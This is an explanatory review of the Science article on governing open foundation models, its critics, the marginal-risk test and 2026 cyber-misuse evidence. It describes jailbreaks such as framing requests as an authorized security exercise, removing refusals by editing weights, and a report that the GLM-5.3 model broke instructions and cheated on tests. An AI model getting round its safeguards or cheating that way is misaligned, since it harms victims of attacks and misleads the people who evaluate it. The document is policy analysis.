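# "Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models" (Bommasani et al., Science 2024): Its Argument and Its Critics

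## The paper, its terms and the two sides of the dispute

*Considerations for governing open foundation models* is a three-page policy article about how governments should treat AI models that anyone can download. Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), ten authors from Stanford, Princeton, MIT and Georgetown, published it in *Science* on 11 October 2024. A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that developers can build many applications on. The abstract's two examples are GPT-4, which OpenAI offered only as an online service, and Llama 3.1, which Meta lets people download.

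According to the abstract, open models can promote competition, speed up innovation and distribute power. Bommasani et al. acknowledge a growing concern that such models also bring distinct risks. Most proposed rules do not mention open models by name, but their main warning is that some of these rules could still disproportionately harm the developers and users who depend on open release.

### From workshop to journal article

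The article goes back to a workshop that Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy and Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) held in September 2023. Negotiators in Brussels were then deciding whether the EU's AI Act should exempt open models, and members of the US Congress had asked Meta to explain why it had released one. Kevin Klyman, one of the article's ten authors, described the workshop in *How to Promote Responsible Open Foundation Models* (2023), published by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI). Many of the speakers came from organizations that release or promote open models and software, including Meta, Mozilla, Hugging Face and EleutherAI. William Isaac of Google DeepMind was more guarded, saying that releasing highly capable systems always involves tradeoffs. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor and another of the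 article's authors, asked whether the *marginal risk* of foundation models, meaning the risk they add beyond a stated baseline, makes regulation necessary at all.

HAI published the group's policy brief on 13 December 2023, under the same title as the later *Science* article. The brief sets out the argument at length (Bommasani, Kapoor et al., 2023). In a blog post that week, *Are open foundation models actually more risky than closed ones*, members of the team wrote that the brief drew on lessons from the workshop and that a longer paper with a wider group of experts would follow. Organizers and speakers from the workshop then reviewed the evidence together. One of the organizers told Princeton Engineering (2024) that they found very little evidence that openly released language models help bad actors more than closed ones do.

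### Weights, fine-tuning and the scale of release

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. On the web page for the brief, Stanford HAI (2023) describes a trained model as essentially one configuration of billions of these numbers. Training is the expensive part. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), who make the opposing case in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, estimated that Meta spent between $1.7 million and $3.4 million to train the largest Llama 2 model. Running it on a 750-word prompt costs between 0.2 and 6 cents. The weights fit in a file of about 129 gigabytes, and anyone who copies that file has the finished model.

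People who download a model can also fine-tune it, which means training it further to change how it behaves. Fine-tuning costs far less than training a model from scratch. A business can use it to adapt a model to its own work, and a malicious user can use it to remove the refusals that the developer trained in. The developer can inspect the training examples that customers send when they fine-tune through its own service, but it can't inspect those used to fine-tune a downloaded copy.

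In the brief, Bommasani and colleagues describe how much access developers give to their models using a seven-step scale adapted from the researcher Irene Solaiman. Two of the steps involve an API, a connection through which a customer's software sends requests to a model on someone else's computers.

| Step | What outsiders get | Example in the brief (as of 2023) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fully closed | Nothing | Flamingo (Google DeepMind) |
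| 2. Hosted access | Use through a website | Pi (Inflection) |
| 3. API access to the model | Use from their own software | GPT-4 (OpenAI) |
| 4. API access to fine-tuning | The same, plus fine-tuning on the developer's terms | GPT-3.5 (OpenAI) |
| 5. Weights available | A copy to run and alter | Llama 2 (Meta) |
| 6. Weights, data and code, with use restrictions | A copy, its training data and its code, under a license that forbids some uses | BLOOM (BigScience) |
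| 7. Weights, data and code, without use restrictions | The same, for any use | GPT-NeoX (EleutherAI) |

Bommasani et al. define an open model as one whose weights are widely available, whatever else the developer releases. This puts the line between the fourth and fifth steps, so every model on the first four is closed.

The line between open and closed models falls at the release of the weights because the developer's control ends there. A company that discovers misuse of its closed model can restrict or cut off access. Nobody can recall released weights, and Stanford CRFM's page for a companion paper adds that developers cannot monitor or moderate how people use them. License terms help little because a malicious user can ignore them. Meta's license for Llama 2, for example, restricts companies with more than 700 million monthly users, which is one reason Llama 2 is not open source in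 the traditional sense. Even limited sharing can lead to full release. Meta at first gave the weights of the original LLaMA only to approved researchers, but someone leaked them a week later, as Seger and colleagues recount.

In the brief, the authors concede that a single line between open and closed models is cruder than a scale of openness. Attackers can get around the safeguards of closed models too. A hostile group could also use open data and code to train a comparable model without obtaining the weights, though this would be expensive. Seger and colleagues estimated the computing cost of a leading model in 2023 at $10 million to $100 million.

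### The case for open models

The brief's first argument for open models concerns power. A company that runs a closed model decides how its customers may use it, while customers using an open model can decide for themselves. The company may also sell its own products built on the model, and so shape the market its customers compete in. If many products depend on one model, they form what Bommasani and colleagues call a monoculture. A small business that can choose among several open models, often cheaper than the closed ones, depends less on any single supplier.

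In 2023 this argument rested mostly on how earlier digital markets had behaved. Prices since then support part of it. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that the best open model scored three points below the best closed one on a general index of ability and cost 60% as much. Mozilla campaigns for open software, but the ranking comes from an outside testing firm. James Landay, a director of Stanford HAI, describes another kind of dependence in the institute's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026). When a US export-control order forced Anthropic to take two of its newest closed models offline in 2026, the people relying on them lost access because of a dispute they had no part in.

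The second benefit is innovation, because some research requires access to a model's weights. The brief's examples include interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), the public development of watermarks, some security research and work on making models cheaper to train and run. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, told Axios (*OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, 2026) that losing access to Chinese open models would be a "big problem for doing research".

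The brief's economic figures are weaker evidence. One is a forecast that generative AI will become a $1.3 trillion market by 2032, but this includes closed models. Another is a European Commission estimate that about €1 billion invested in open-source software had an economic impact of €65 billion to €95 billion, but the two sides disagree about whether open models resemble open-source software in this respect.

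The authors had measurements for the third benefit, transparency, from the Foundation Model Transparency Index. This scorecard gives companies up to 100 points for disclosing such things as their training data, computing power, risk tests and usage policies. In the 2023 edition, open developers scored on average 20 points higher than closed ones and led on every part of the supply chain. Only three of the ten companies, Meta, Hugging Face and Stability AI, had open flagship models, so the lead was based on few cases.

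The open developers' lead looks less secure in the newest edition. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on a revised list of indicators, and the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41. Stanford CRFM's summary of the results, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), reports that the five open developers still outscored the eight closed ones overall and in every domain. But IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three of the most influential open developers, averaged 30. The published averages imply about 50 points for the open group and about 35 for the closed group. Without IBM, which scored 95, the open lead shrinks to roughly five points.

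Another possible explanation for the remaining lead is that business customers prompt developers to disclose more. IBM and AI21 sell mainly to other businesses, and so does Writer, a closed developer that finished in the top three with them. Stanford CRFM concludes that openness "isn't sufficient for" transparency. Five of the brief's ten authors also co-wrote the 2025 index, which makes a result this awkward for their earlier argument easier to trust.

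Landay goes further by questioning how much weights can reveal. He says they let a user run a model on a private machine and keep data away from other companies, but the user still cannot see what the developer trained it on or why it behaves as it does. "That's not an open model," he says. "That's open distribution." His standard for a truly open-source model includes the code, the tooling and the training data, or at least an account of the data that outsiders can audit. Only the last two steps on the brief's scale come near that standard. In August 2026, Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none supplied the training data information that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

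The brief states that outsiders can better assess a model when the developer releases the training data with it, but its definition of an open model requires only the weights. Only a small share of the models it defends therefore offer the full transparency benefit. Landay does not conclude that governments should restrict models released without their training data. He agrees with the instinct behind the industry's defense of open weights, and wants universities to build models that include the data.

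### The case for holding some models back

Seger and colleagues, more than twenty researchers led from the Centre for the Governance of AI, accept much of the case for releasing the models of 2023 openly. They write that open release had brought substantial net benefits for most software and AI development, and that existing models arguably fell short of the threshold for the most extreme harms. Their argument is about "highly capable" models, which perform well across a broad range of cognitive tasks, often as well as a person or better. They thought it prudent to assume that the next generation could help a non-expert obtain a biological weapon, or give attackers new ways to disable critical infrastructure. They argue that the risks of releasing some highly capable models may outweigh the benefits, and that developers should withhold the weights of those models, at least at first.

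The argument depends heavily on release being permanent. A developer who learns of a dangerous use after release can publish a safer version, but people who want that use will keep the old one. Safeguards on the released copy are also easy to defeat. Users could switch off the safety filter of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, by deleting one line of code.

Defenders of openness answer that publication helps those who fix flaws more than those who exploit them, as it often has in software. Seger and colleagues reply that AI models differ from software. Software flaws are easy for attackers to find anyway, a patch usually removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver the patch to everyone. With AI models, researchers often cannot locate the source of a fault, the remedies are partial, and a safety update may remove abilities that users want to keep. They conclude only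 tentatively that openness will tend to favor attackers as models grow more capable, because the balance varies with the model and the use.

They then ask how much of the benefit needs open weights at all:

- Outside scrutiny can come from independent auditors, or from testers whom the developer pays to find failures. A developer can also release a model in stages and watch how people use each version.
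- Researchers can work through a special API with deeper access, or download the weights after the developer has checked who they are.
- Control over AI has several parts. Open release gives more people a hand in developing and applying models, but it gives the general public little say over how companies or governments use them. For that the authors look to regulation and to public deliberation over major decisions.

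The paper predicted that progress at the frontier would stay with well-funded laboratories, because few others could pay for the computing. It added that a company that releases a model can use outsiders' improvements in its own products. The strong open models of 2026 are consistent with the prediction about the frontier, since companies such as Alibaba and Moonshot AI built them, but they put more pressure on closed laboratories' prices than the paper predicted.

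The paper acknowledges that the alternatives have drawbacks. Interpretability research needs full or nearly full access to a model. A developer that chooses its own auditors can choose friendly ones, and researchers who need a company's permission may be limited to studying what the company allows. Elizabeth Seger, now at the Tony Blair Institute, told *MIT Technology Review* in 2026 that the clearest argument for open models is preventing a mass concentration of power, according to a summary in *Media Monitor* (2026). The alternatives in her paper are least developed for that benefit.

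### Who holds these views in 2026

The dispute reached Washington in July 2026, after the Chinese open model Kimi K3 came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost and US officials began to weigh restrictions. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and dozens of other companies responded with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They grant that developers cannot control weights once they are released, but argue that open models widen access, strengthen competition and give defenders the tools they need. Google and OpenAI abstained at first but later signed. Anthropic, which sells the closed Claude models, did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a company statement that Anthropic had never advocated a ban and that open models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good". He called for mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable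 models, open or closed, and doubted that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers.

Both camps have money at stake. Companies that sell closed models gain if regulation slows competitors that give theirs away. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that White House adviser David Sacks was among those who accused Anthropic of using safety to defend its business. Amodei concedes that a ban on Chinese models would protect American AI companies, though he says that was never his goal. The letter's signatories include chipmakers and cloud companies, which earn money when customers run downloaded models, and start-ups that want cheap models to build on.

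Bommasani and colleagues disagree with their critics about risk, evidence and regulation. They judge risk by what an open model adds to the tools people already have, while Seger and colleagues give more weight to what a future model could do once nobody can withdraw it. The two sides also differ over the evidence on misuse, and over whether its scarcity in 2023 was a reason to wait or to prepare. On regulation, Bommasani and colleagues fear that liability and licensing rules would severely hinder open development without meaningfully reducing harm, whereas their critics expect that some developers will release dangerous models unless governments have the power to stop them.

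## What marginal risk means and whether it is the right test

Bommasani and colleagues put one question at the center of their 2023 brief. How much do open models add to the risk of misuse, compared with (a) closed models or (b) technology that people already have, such as web search? The quantity they ask for is a difference:

*marginal risk = risk with the model − risk at the baseline*

If a harm was already common and an open model makes it slightly more common, the marginal risk is small but the total risk is large.

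Marginal risk also depends on the baseline. Suppose a scammer wants a thousand emails, each written to suit its recipient. A search engine can't write them, so an open model adds real risk compared with web search. It adds little compared with a closed model that will write the same emails if the scammer describes them as marketing. It adds more if the closed model's provider is good at spotting scammers and closing their accounts.

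### The six steps

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned the question into a procedure. The 25 authors include people from Meta, Hugging Face and GitHub as well as academics. They adapted the procedure from threat modeling, a practice in computer security in which engineers work out who might attack a system and how. An analyst applies it to one misuse vector at a time, meaning one specific way of doing harm with a model. For scam emails it would go like this:

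1. Identify the threat. Who would send the emails, by what method and with what resources? A lone fraudster works differently from a state agency.
2. Describe the existing risk, leaving open models out. Scammers sent deceptive emails long before language models could write them, and the analyst needs to know how much damage they did.
3. Describe the existing defenses, again leaving open models out. These include spam filters, warnings built into operating systems, and laws against fraud.
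4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. A filter may catch a scam email whether a person or a model wrote it, in which case the open model adds little. With other vectors a model may do something new, or produce so much material that it overwhelms the police.
5. Judge how easily people could defend against the added risk. Defenses change in response to attacks, and defenders can use open models too.
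6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, such as how fast models will improve or how cheap they will become to run.

The fourth step also allows other comparisons, for example between releasing a model's weights and offering the model only through an API. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that the closed option is safe.

The procedure does not always favor openness. Kapoor and colleagues applied it to two kinds of misuse and judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws but considerable for sexual images altered without the subject's consent.

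### Seven studies, six of them incomplete

Kapoor and colleagues then chose one existing study for each of seven misuse vectors and marked it on every step. Their appendix explains each mark:

| Misuse vector | Threat | Existing risk | Existing defenses | Evidence of marginal risk | Ease of defense | Uncertainty and assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spear-phishing | Full | Partial | None | None | Partial | None |
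| Cyberattacks | Partial | None | Partial | None | Partial | None |
| Disinformation | Full | Partial | None | None | Partial | Full |
| Biological weapons | Full | None | Partial | None | None | None |
| Voice-cloning scams | Full | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Full |
| Non-consensual intimate images | Full | Partial | None | Partial | Partial | None |
| Child sexual abuse material | Full | Full | Full | Full | Full | Full |

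Of the seven studies, only the one by Thiel and colleagues, on child sexual abuse material, completed all six steps. Four got no credit for evidence of marginal risk. Gopal and colleagues' study, on biological weapons, did not compare the model's help with what anyone can find on the internet, or examine whether people could get the same help from a closed model by bypassing its safeguards.

Kapoor and colleagues caution that an incomplete study is not necessarily flawed, but that it does not show on its own that open models increase the risk to society. They did not require studies to compare open models with anything else to be included, so some of the low marks went to researchers who were answering a different question.

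The paper by Seger and colleagues, assessed in the cyberattack row, lost marks for describing malware only in broad terms and for giving no evidence that open models had contributed to cyberattacks. But its main argument concerned models more capable than those of 2023, for which no record of incidents could have existed. The review therefore supports the modest conclusion in Kapoor and colleagues' abstract that research up to early 2024 could not establish the marginal risk for most vectors. The risk could still be high or low.

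### What the authors leave out

Kapoor and colleagues admit three limits to their procedure. It cannot weigh the added risk of a release against its added benefits or the downsides of not releasing, so it cannot settle by itself whether a developer should publish a model. It covers only known kinds of harm. And it can show where several parties need to act together, but it cannot make them do so. To reduce non-consensual sexual images, for example, model developers would have to coordinate with social media platforms and with sites such as CivitAI, where users share adapted models.

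In a footnote, "Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models" also sets aside scenarios in which AI systems take over, calling them speculative. For critics who worry mostly about such scenarios, the marginal risk test leaves out the main risk.

### From a question about open models to a company rule

A US government report on open models adopted the marginal risk test in July 2024. The January 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of the science by a large international group of experts, described a high-level consensus that people should judge the risks of openness by marginal risk. Bommasani was one of that edition's many writers, so its support for the test was not wholly independent.

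Companies also took up the idea for their own models, most of them closed. In June 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reviewed the safety frameworks of its six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. These frameworks set out which dangerous abilities would lead a company to add safeguards or stop a release, and all six included some comparison with existing tools or other companies' models. But companies use the comparison to decide how much protection their next model needs, whereas Kapoor and colleagues wanted to know whether open models as a class make society less safe.

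The latest edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), is more cautious about the test. It still adapts its table of release options from Bommasani's work, but it describes marginal risk as "one approach" and calls it "complex in practice". Predicting what people will do with a model after release is hard, and the answer changes with the setting.

Developers of open models have adopted the test too. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026), written for the safety organization Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, uses marginal risk to decide how strictly a model should be evaluated. A model that outperforms the best closed ones gets the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continuous monitoring. A model about as good as the best closed ones gets standard tests, and one well below them needs only simplified evaluation. Tse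 and colleagues also observe that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models against baselines.

### Small steps and a moving baseline

If each new model becomes part of the baseline for the next, a series of small increases in risk can add up to a large one. Suppose ten releases each add 5% to the risk that existed just before them. Every developer can truthfully report an increase of 5%, but the total has risen by 63% (1.05^10 ≈ 1.63). A rule that blocked any release adding more than 10% would allow all ten if it compared each model with the one before. If it measured from the starting point, the second release would break the rule by bringing the total increase to 10.25%. A developer could also get around a rule that compares each model only with the last by splitting one large advance into several small ones.

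*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a paper from the 2025 ICML machine learning conference, distinguishes two baselines for measuring marginal risk. A "pre-AI" baseline is a world without modern AI systems, such as one with only the technology of 2023. A "post-AI" baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. The paper found that developers were inconsistent in their safety policies about which baseline they meant.

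The problem is worse for open models because a company cannot withdraw them to lower the baseline again, as it can with a closed model. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) concludes that developers should not justify an open release by comparing it with their previous open release, and calls the practice "a slippery slope".

A fixed baseline avoids the drift, and researchers can work with one. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates how each part of an attack would go without language models, using historical frequencies, past cases and expert review, and then estimates how much the models add. The method is harder to apply to a loss of human control over AI, because there is no earlier record to serve as a baseline.

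But the Frontier Model Forum lists drawbacks of a fixed baseline too. Threats change for reasons unrelated to AI, and a developer that keeps to the 2023 standard may fall behind rivals that don't. Also, if nine similar models are already on thousands of computers, withholding a tenth may prevent very little, and only a moving baseline takes this into account. The illustration assumes that every release adds something new, but a tenth model with the same abilities as the ninth might not.

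Governments need to measure both how much a particular release would change risk and how far total risk has risen. This is compatible with the ICML paper's recommendations that developers state which baseline they use, be more open about risk factors, and be ready to reduce total risk by the time it becomes unacceptable.

The objection only partly applies to Kapoor and colleagues. Their second and third steps describe a world without any open models, so earlier open releases cannot make later ones look harmless. But they also use closed models as a baseline, and that baseline changes. If attackers can get past closed models' safeguards, open models look safer by comparison as closed models become more capable, even if the danger from both is growing. The objection applies fully to companies that compare each new model with the latest ones on the market.

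### Using competitors as the baseline

Some companies allow themselves to weaken their safeguards if a competitor's are weaker. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues examined this practice for the Centre for the Governance of AI in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (2025). Of the thirteen organizations that had published safety frameworks by October 2025, at least six referred explicitly or implicitly to risk relative to competitors.

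OpenAI's framework at that time had the most detailed conditions. If another developer released a highly dangerous system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI could lower its own, but only after rigorously confirming the facts and judging that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". It would also have to announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Anthropic's policy allowed a similar step because the company would add little to the existing risk, and committed it to pressing the US government for regulation.

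Williams and colleagues doubt that a company can make these judgments reliably. It would have to measure a rival's model when it struggles to measure its own, and find out about safeguards that the rival may keep secret. Even with perfect information, the total risk from misuse would stay the same only under certain conditions:

- Criminals know that the less protected model exists and can do what they want.
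- They can switch to it easily. Moving from a closed model to an open one may take computing power and skill that they lack.
- They gain nothing from using the two models together.

Other risks grow with the number of users or models. If a chatbot sometimes gives dangerous medical advice, a second company that drops its protections exposes a second group of people. If one model has a 1% chance of escaping human control, a second such model roughly doubles the chance that at least one will.

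Williams and colleagues expect standards to erode, either through a rapid race to the bottom that a single careless company could set off or through many small reductions that could accumulate unnoticed. The companies' best reply is that strict safeguards on one model achieve little when criminals can freely use another that is just as capable. Williams and colleagues find that intuitively reasonable. They object to the choice of baseline, but they call marginal risk in general "a sensible approach" and add that absolute risk is harder to measure, because catastrophes are rare and there is little evidence for estimating their probability.

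That complaint is about company policy. Kapoor and colleagues compare open and closed models to inform research and regulation, and never propose that a developer drop its safeguards to match a rival. Still, the practice affects the case for open models. Microsoft's framework includes available open models in its baseline, and Google's lets the company adjust its security levels when public models with similar abilities have weaker security. A powerful open release could therefore lead closed developers to relax their own protections. An analyst who followed the six steps for a single misuse vector could easily miss this drawback of the release.

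### When others are reckless too

Another objection is moral, since people do not usually accept "others are doing it" as an excuse for endangering strangers. Williams and colleagues point out that an aviation company could hardly persuade a regulator to relax its safety rules because a competitor had caused more deaths.

They also use an example from law to show a flaw in how marginal risk is counted. A worker spends a career at five asbestos mines, and exposure at any two of them is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's owner can correctly say that the worker would have become ill anyway. Each owner's marginal contribution is therefore zero, although together they caused the illness. Courts in some jurisdictions would hold all of them liable. If several developers each release a model that would be enough for a disaster, they are in the same position as the mine owners.

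Defenders of the test can answer that a government deciding whether to restrict open models needs to know what the restriction would prevent. If it would prevent nothing, blaming the developers doesn't change that. Relative standards are also normal in some industries. Williams and colleagues mention a principle in European transport regulation that a new system must be at least as safe as the best existing ones. However, that principle holds newcomers to the safest current practice, so it doesn't support a company that only matches its least careful competitor.

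The strength of the complaint depends on who created the baseline. It is weak against a comparison with web search, because running a library or a search engine isn't reckless. It is much stronger against a company that defends its own model by pointing to a rival's unsafe one. The comparison between open and closed models falls in between. If both are equally dangerous, the marginal risk of openness is zero, which is a good argument for treating them alike but no reason to leave either unregulated.

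### Who has to prove what

The remaining objection is that the marginal risk test makes release the default until those who fear harm have made their case. It applies most directly to the version of the test that Kapoor and colleagues propose. They advise policymakers that governments can consider further measures, including strengthening the targets of attacks, if research reduces the uncertainty about a misuse vector and shows that the marginal risk is serious. They add that governments should impose heavy compliance burdens on open developers only with sufficient justification.

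"Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models" acknowledges that open release is permanent. A developer who wrongly holds a model back for a year can still publish it later, and the loss is a year of benefits. This difference makes a case for waiting even if the danger is uncertain.

Kapoor and colleagues have a serious reply. Waiting also harms researchers, small companies and anyone left depending on a few suppliers, and a delay can last much longer than a year if nobody defines what evidence would end it. No developer can prove that a model will never help anyone do harm, so governments that demanded such proof would in effect ban open release. Kapoor and colleagues also ask governments to fund independent research into the risks, rather than simply telling critics to find the evidence themselves.

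The reply succeeds against a demand for complete proof, but it doesn't justify making release the default for the most capable models. Testing before release can supply much of the missing evidence, and the developer is best placed to do it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* advises developers of open models not to release them without evaluating the risks, and to allow in their tests for users who remove the safeguards. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers simulate this by fine-tuning a model for harmful tasks and comparing the result with existing open and closed models. This estimates marginal risk while the developer can still decide against release. According to the framework that Z.AI co-wrote, selected security partners tested its GLM-5.3 model first, and the company released the full weights only after the safety evaluations were complete.

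## What the evidence shows about misuse of open models

In their 2023 brief, Bommasani and colleagues judged the evidence on most kinds of misuse too weak to show that open models add much risk. Researchers have since studied cyberattacks most closely. They have run a few good trials in biology and done very little work on disinformation and voice cloning.

### Cyberattacks: a shrinking lead

Bommasani and colleagues expected code-writing models to improve both attacks and defenses. Kapoor and colleagues made a similar assumption in 2024 when they gave automated vulnerability detection a low risk rating. They assumed defenders would keep the better tools for finding vulnerabilities, the flaws that let an attacker into a system. But after finding a flaw, an attacker still has to write an exploit, the code that takes advantage of it, and then work through the victim's network. Government institutes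 now test whether models can carry out these later steps without help.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, its first comparison of open and closed models, in July 2026. AISI staff gave the models 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that need ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, an open model that Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models of four months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, also open, matched a closed model that was five months older.

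AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network of about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model released just under seven months earlier. AISI trusts this result less because it used only a few such networks, and a model can stall through poor planning as well as poor hacking skills. The networks also had no active defenders.

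The closed models' lead has shrunk from the six to ten months that AISI measured through most of 2025. The open models were also cheaper to run. A full run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached a similar estimate in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which put the model's hacking ability level with that of Claude Opus 4.6, released four months before it. The newest closed models were well ahead. In ExploitBench, one of CAISI's tests, a model tries to build exploits for 41 real flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine and gets credit for partial progress. GLM-5.2 scored 21%, against 57% for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had offered only to selected organizations.

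Kimi K3 followed in July. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it reached step 17 of the network attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. But it never reached the most serious stage of ExploitBench, where the attacker can run any code on the target. The best closed models reached that stage for about 20 of the 41 flaws.

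An open model passed that stage within weeks. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026 and released the weights about two weeks later. It had built the model by further training GLM-5.2's base model, and wrote on the model page, *GLM-5.3*, that hacking ability "developed faster than we expected". Anthropic researchers then tested the model for *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). According to figures in *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026), GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. In a second set of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4%, Mythos Preview on 6% and GLM-5.2 on none.

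Anthropic's comparison was with a model it had announced in April. CAISI compared GLM-5.3 with the best American models of September, and Vonk reports a much wider gap, with GLM-5.3 scoring 61% on ExploitBench and the leading model scoring 100%. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the research group Epoch AI also puts GLM-5.3 further behind.

| Source | Open model | Measured on | Months behind closed models |
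|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Leading models of January to September 2025 | Internal tests | 6 to 10 |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | 5 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | 4 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated network | Just under 7 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Combined cyber score | About 4 |
| CAISI, reported by Vonk | GLM-5.3 | Combined cyber score | About 4 |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI's cyber index | 6 to 7 |

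Estimates of the gap differ by two or three months depending on the test, about as much as the gap has narrowed since 2025. High scores also call for some caution. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that the security firm Irregular found GLM-5.3 succeeded at multistage attacks but also broke instructions and cheated to reach some correct answers.

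### What attackers can actually use

These gaps compare what models can do, which is different from what a criminal can get them to do. CAISI switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability. Someone using the public versions has to get past those safeguards, so a four-month gap understates how much an open release gives attackers.

GLM-5.2's built-in safeguards depended on how the user framed the request. CAISI found that the model refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, even when testers used publicly known jailbreaks. It refused none of ten exploit-building tasks that had no openly malicious purpose.

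In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% of the time by telling the model that it was taking part in an authorized security exercise, and every time by editing its weights to remove its refusals. The same methods failed against Claude with its safeguards on, partly because customers can't edit Claude's weights. Vonk puts the cost of the editing at about $4,400, or perhaps $1,200 for a team that had done it before. The edited model did no worse on science questions. Other people had put modified copies online within days of GLM-5.3's release.

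Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result, but CAISI's findings on GLM-5.2 are consistent with it, and any laboratory with enough computing power can download GLM-5.3 and repeat the tests. An open model that builds working exploits clearly adds risk compared with the tools of 2023. It adds less ability compared with today's closed models, but people whom the closed companies would refuse or ban can use it. The low rating of 2024 may still be fair for finding flaws, but not for building exploits, which open models can now do.

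### Whether defenders keep up

Kapoor and his co-authors compare AI models with fuzzing tools, which feed a program huge numbers of inputs to find the ones that make it fail. For decades these tools have found flaws faster than people can, and they have mainly helped defenders, who can run them on their own software first. The authors add that ensuring open models also mainly help defenders will require investment.

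Defenders use open models. Z.ai says its GLM models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, including some in the Linux kernel. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* also reports that the AI company Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in after safeguards stopped leading American models from helping. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that two security firms rated GLM-5.2 on par with leading American models at investigating incidents and finding flaws.

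The comparison with fuzzing no longer holds once a flaw has been found. A fuzzer doesn't write the exploit, but a language model can. One Anthropic researcher left GLM-5.3 working on a popular browser for a day, with less than an hour of supervision, and it produced a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Defenders also have to write a fix and get everyone to install it, and an attacker can still succeed against any user who hasn't.

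Closed models can give defenders a head start. Anthropic let selected organizations use Mythos Preview before anyone had a comparable open model, and those organizations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as time for this kind of preparation. If the gap is four to seven months, organizations that take a year to update their systems will not finish before open models catch up.

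There is now also evidence from real attacks. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to the security news site CyberScoop. The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. The agency called the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent but not novel, and said that good security practice would prevent nearly all those it had seen. The rise began just after Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights, but open models can't account for all of it because some attackers used the resold access instead.

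### Phishing and the value of being watched

Spear-phishing means sending deceptive emails written for a particular victim. Bommasani and colleagues argued that both open and closed models could write these emails, and that the text itself was usually harmless. The danger, they said, came from the malware sent with it, which email filters, browsers and operating systems could block.

A reader of the later paper by Kapoor and colleagues asked why they had found no evidence of marginal risk in a study by the researcher Julian Hazell, which showed that language models could help scale up spear-phishing. Kapoor answered that the study hadn't shown that the emails would get past existing defenses, or that open models were riskier than closed ones. A co-author added that a closed model couldn't recognize the emails, because only the link or attachment is malicious. A model that refused to write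 any personalized, persuasive email would be useless to marketers.

The reader replied that a company running a closed service can see more than one email. It has each customer's login details and full history of requests, and can compare customers with one another. A second reader suggested that a provider could at least detect large campaigns afterward. These readers were asking whether a company can catch the person misusing a model, but the authors' answer deals with whether the model can refuse. Bommasani and colleagues had accepted a similar point about voice cloning, where closed providers can require a credit card and trace a recording to the customer who made it.

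Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One group, which Anthropic links to Russian espionage, used Claude to register web domains, set up servers, send phishing emails and check which victims had fallen for them. It targeted more than 20 organizations and took email records from at least eight. For about three weeks, suspected members of the ShinyHunters extortion group used an AI access key stolen from one victim to attack others. Monitoring didn't deter these attackers or stop them in time to prevent serious harm.

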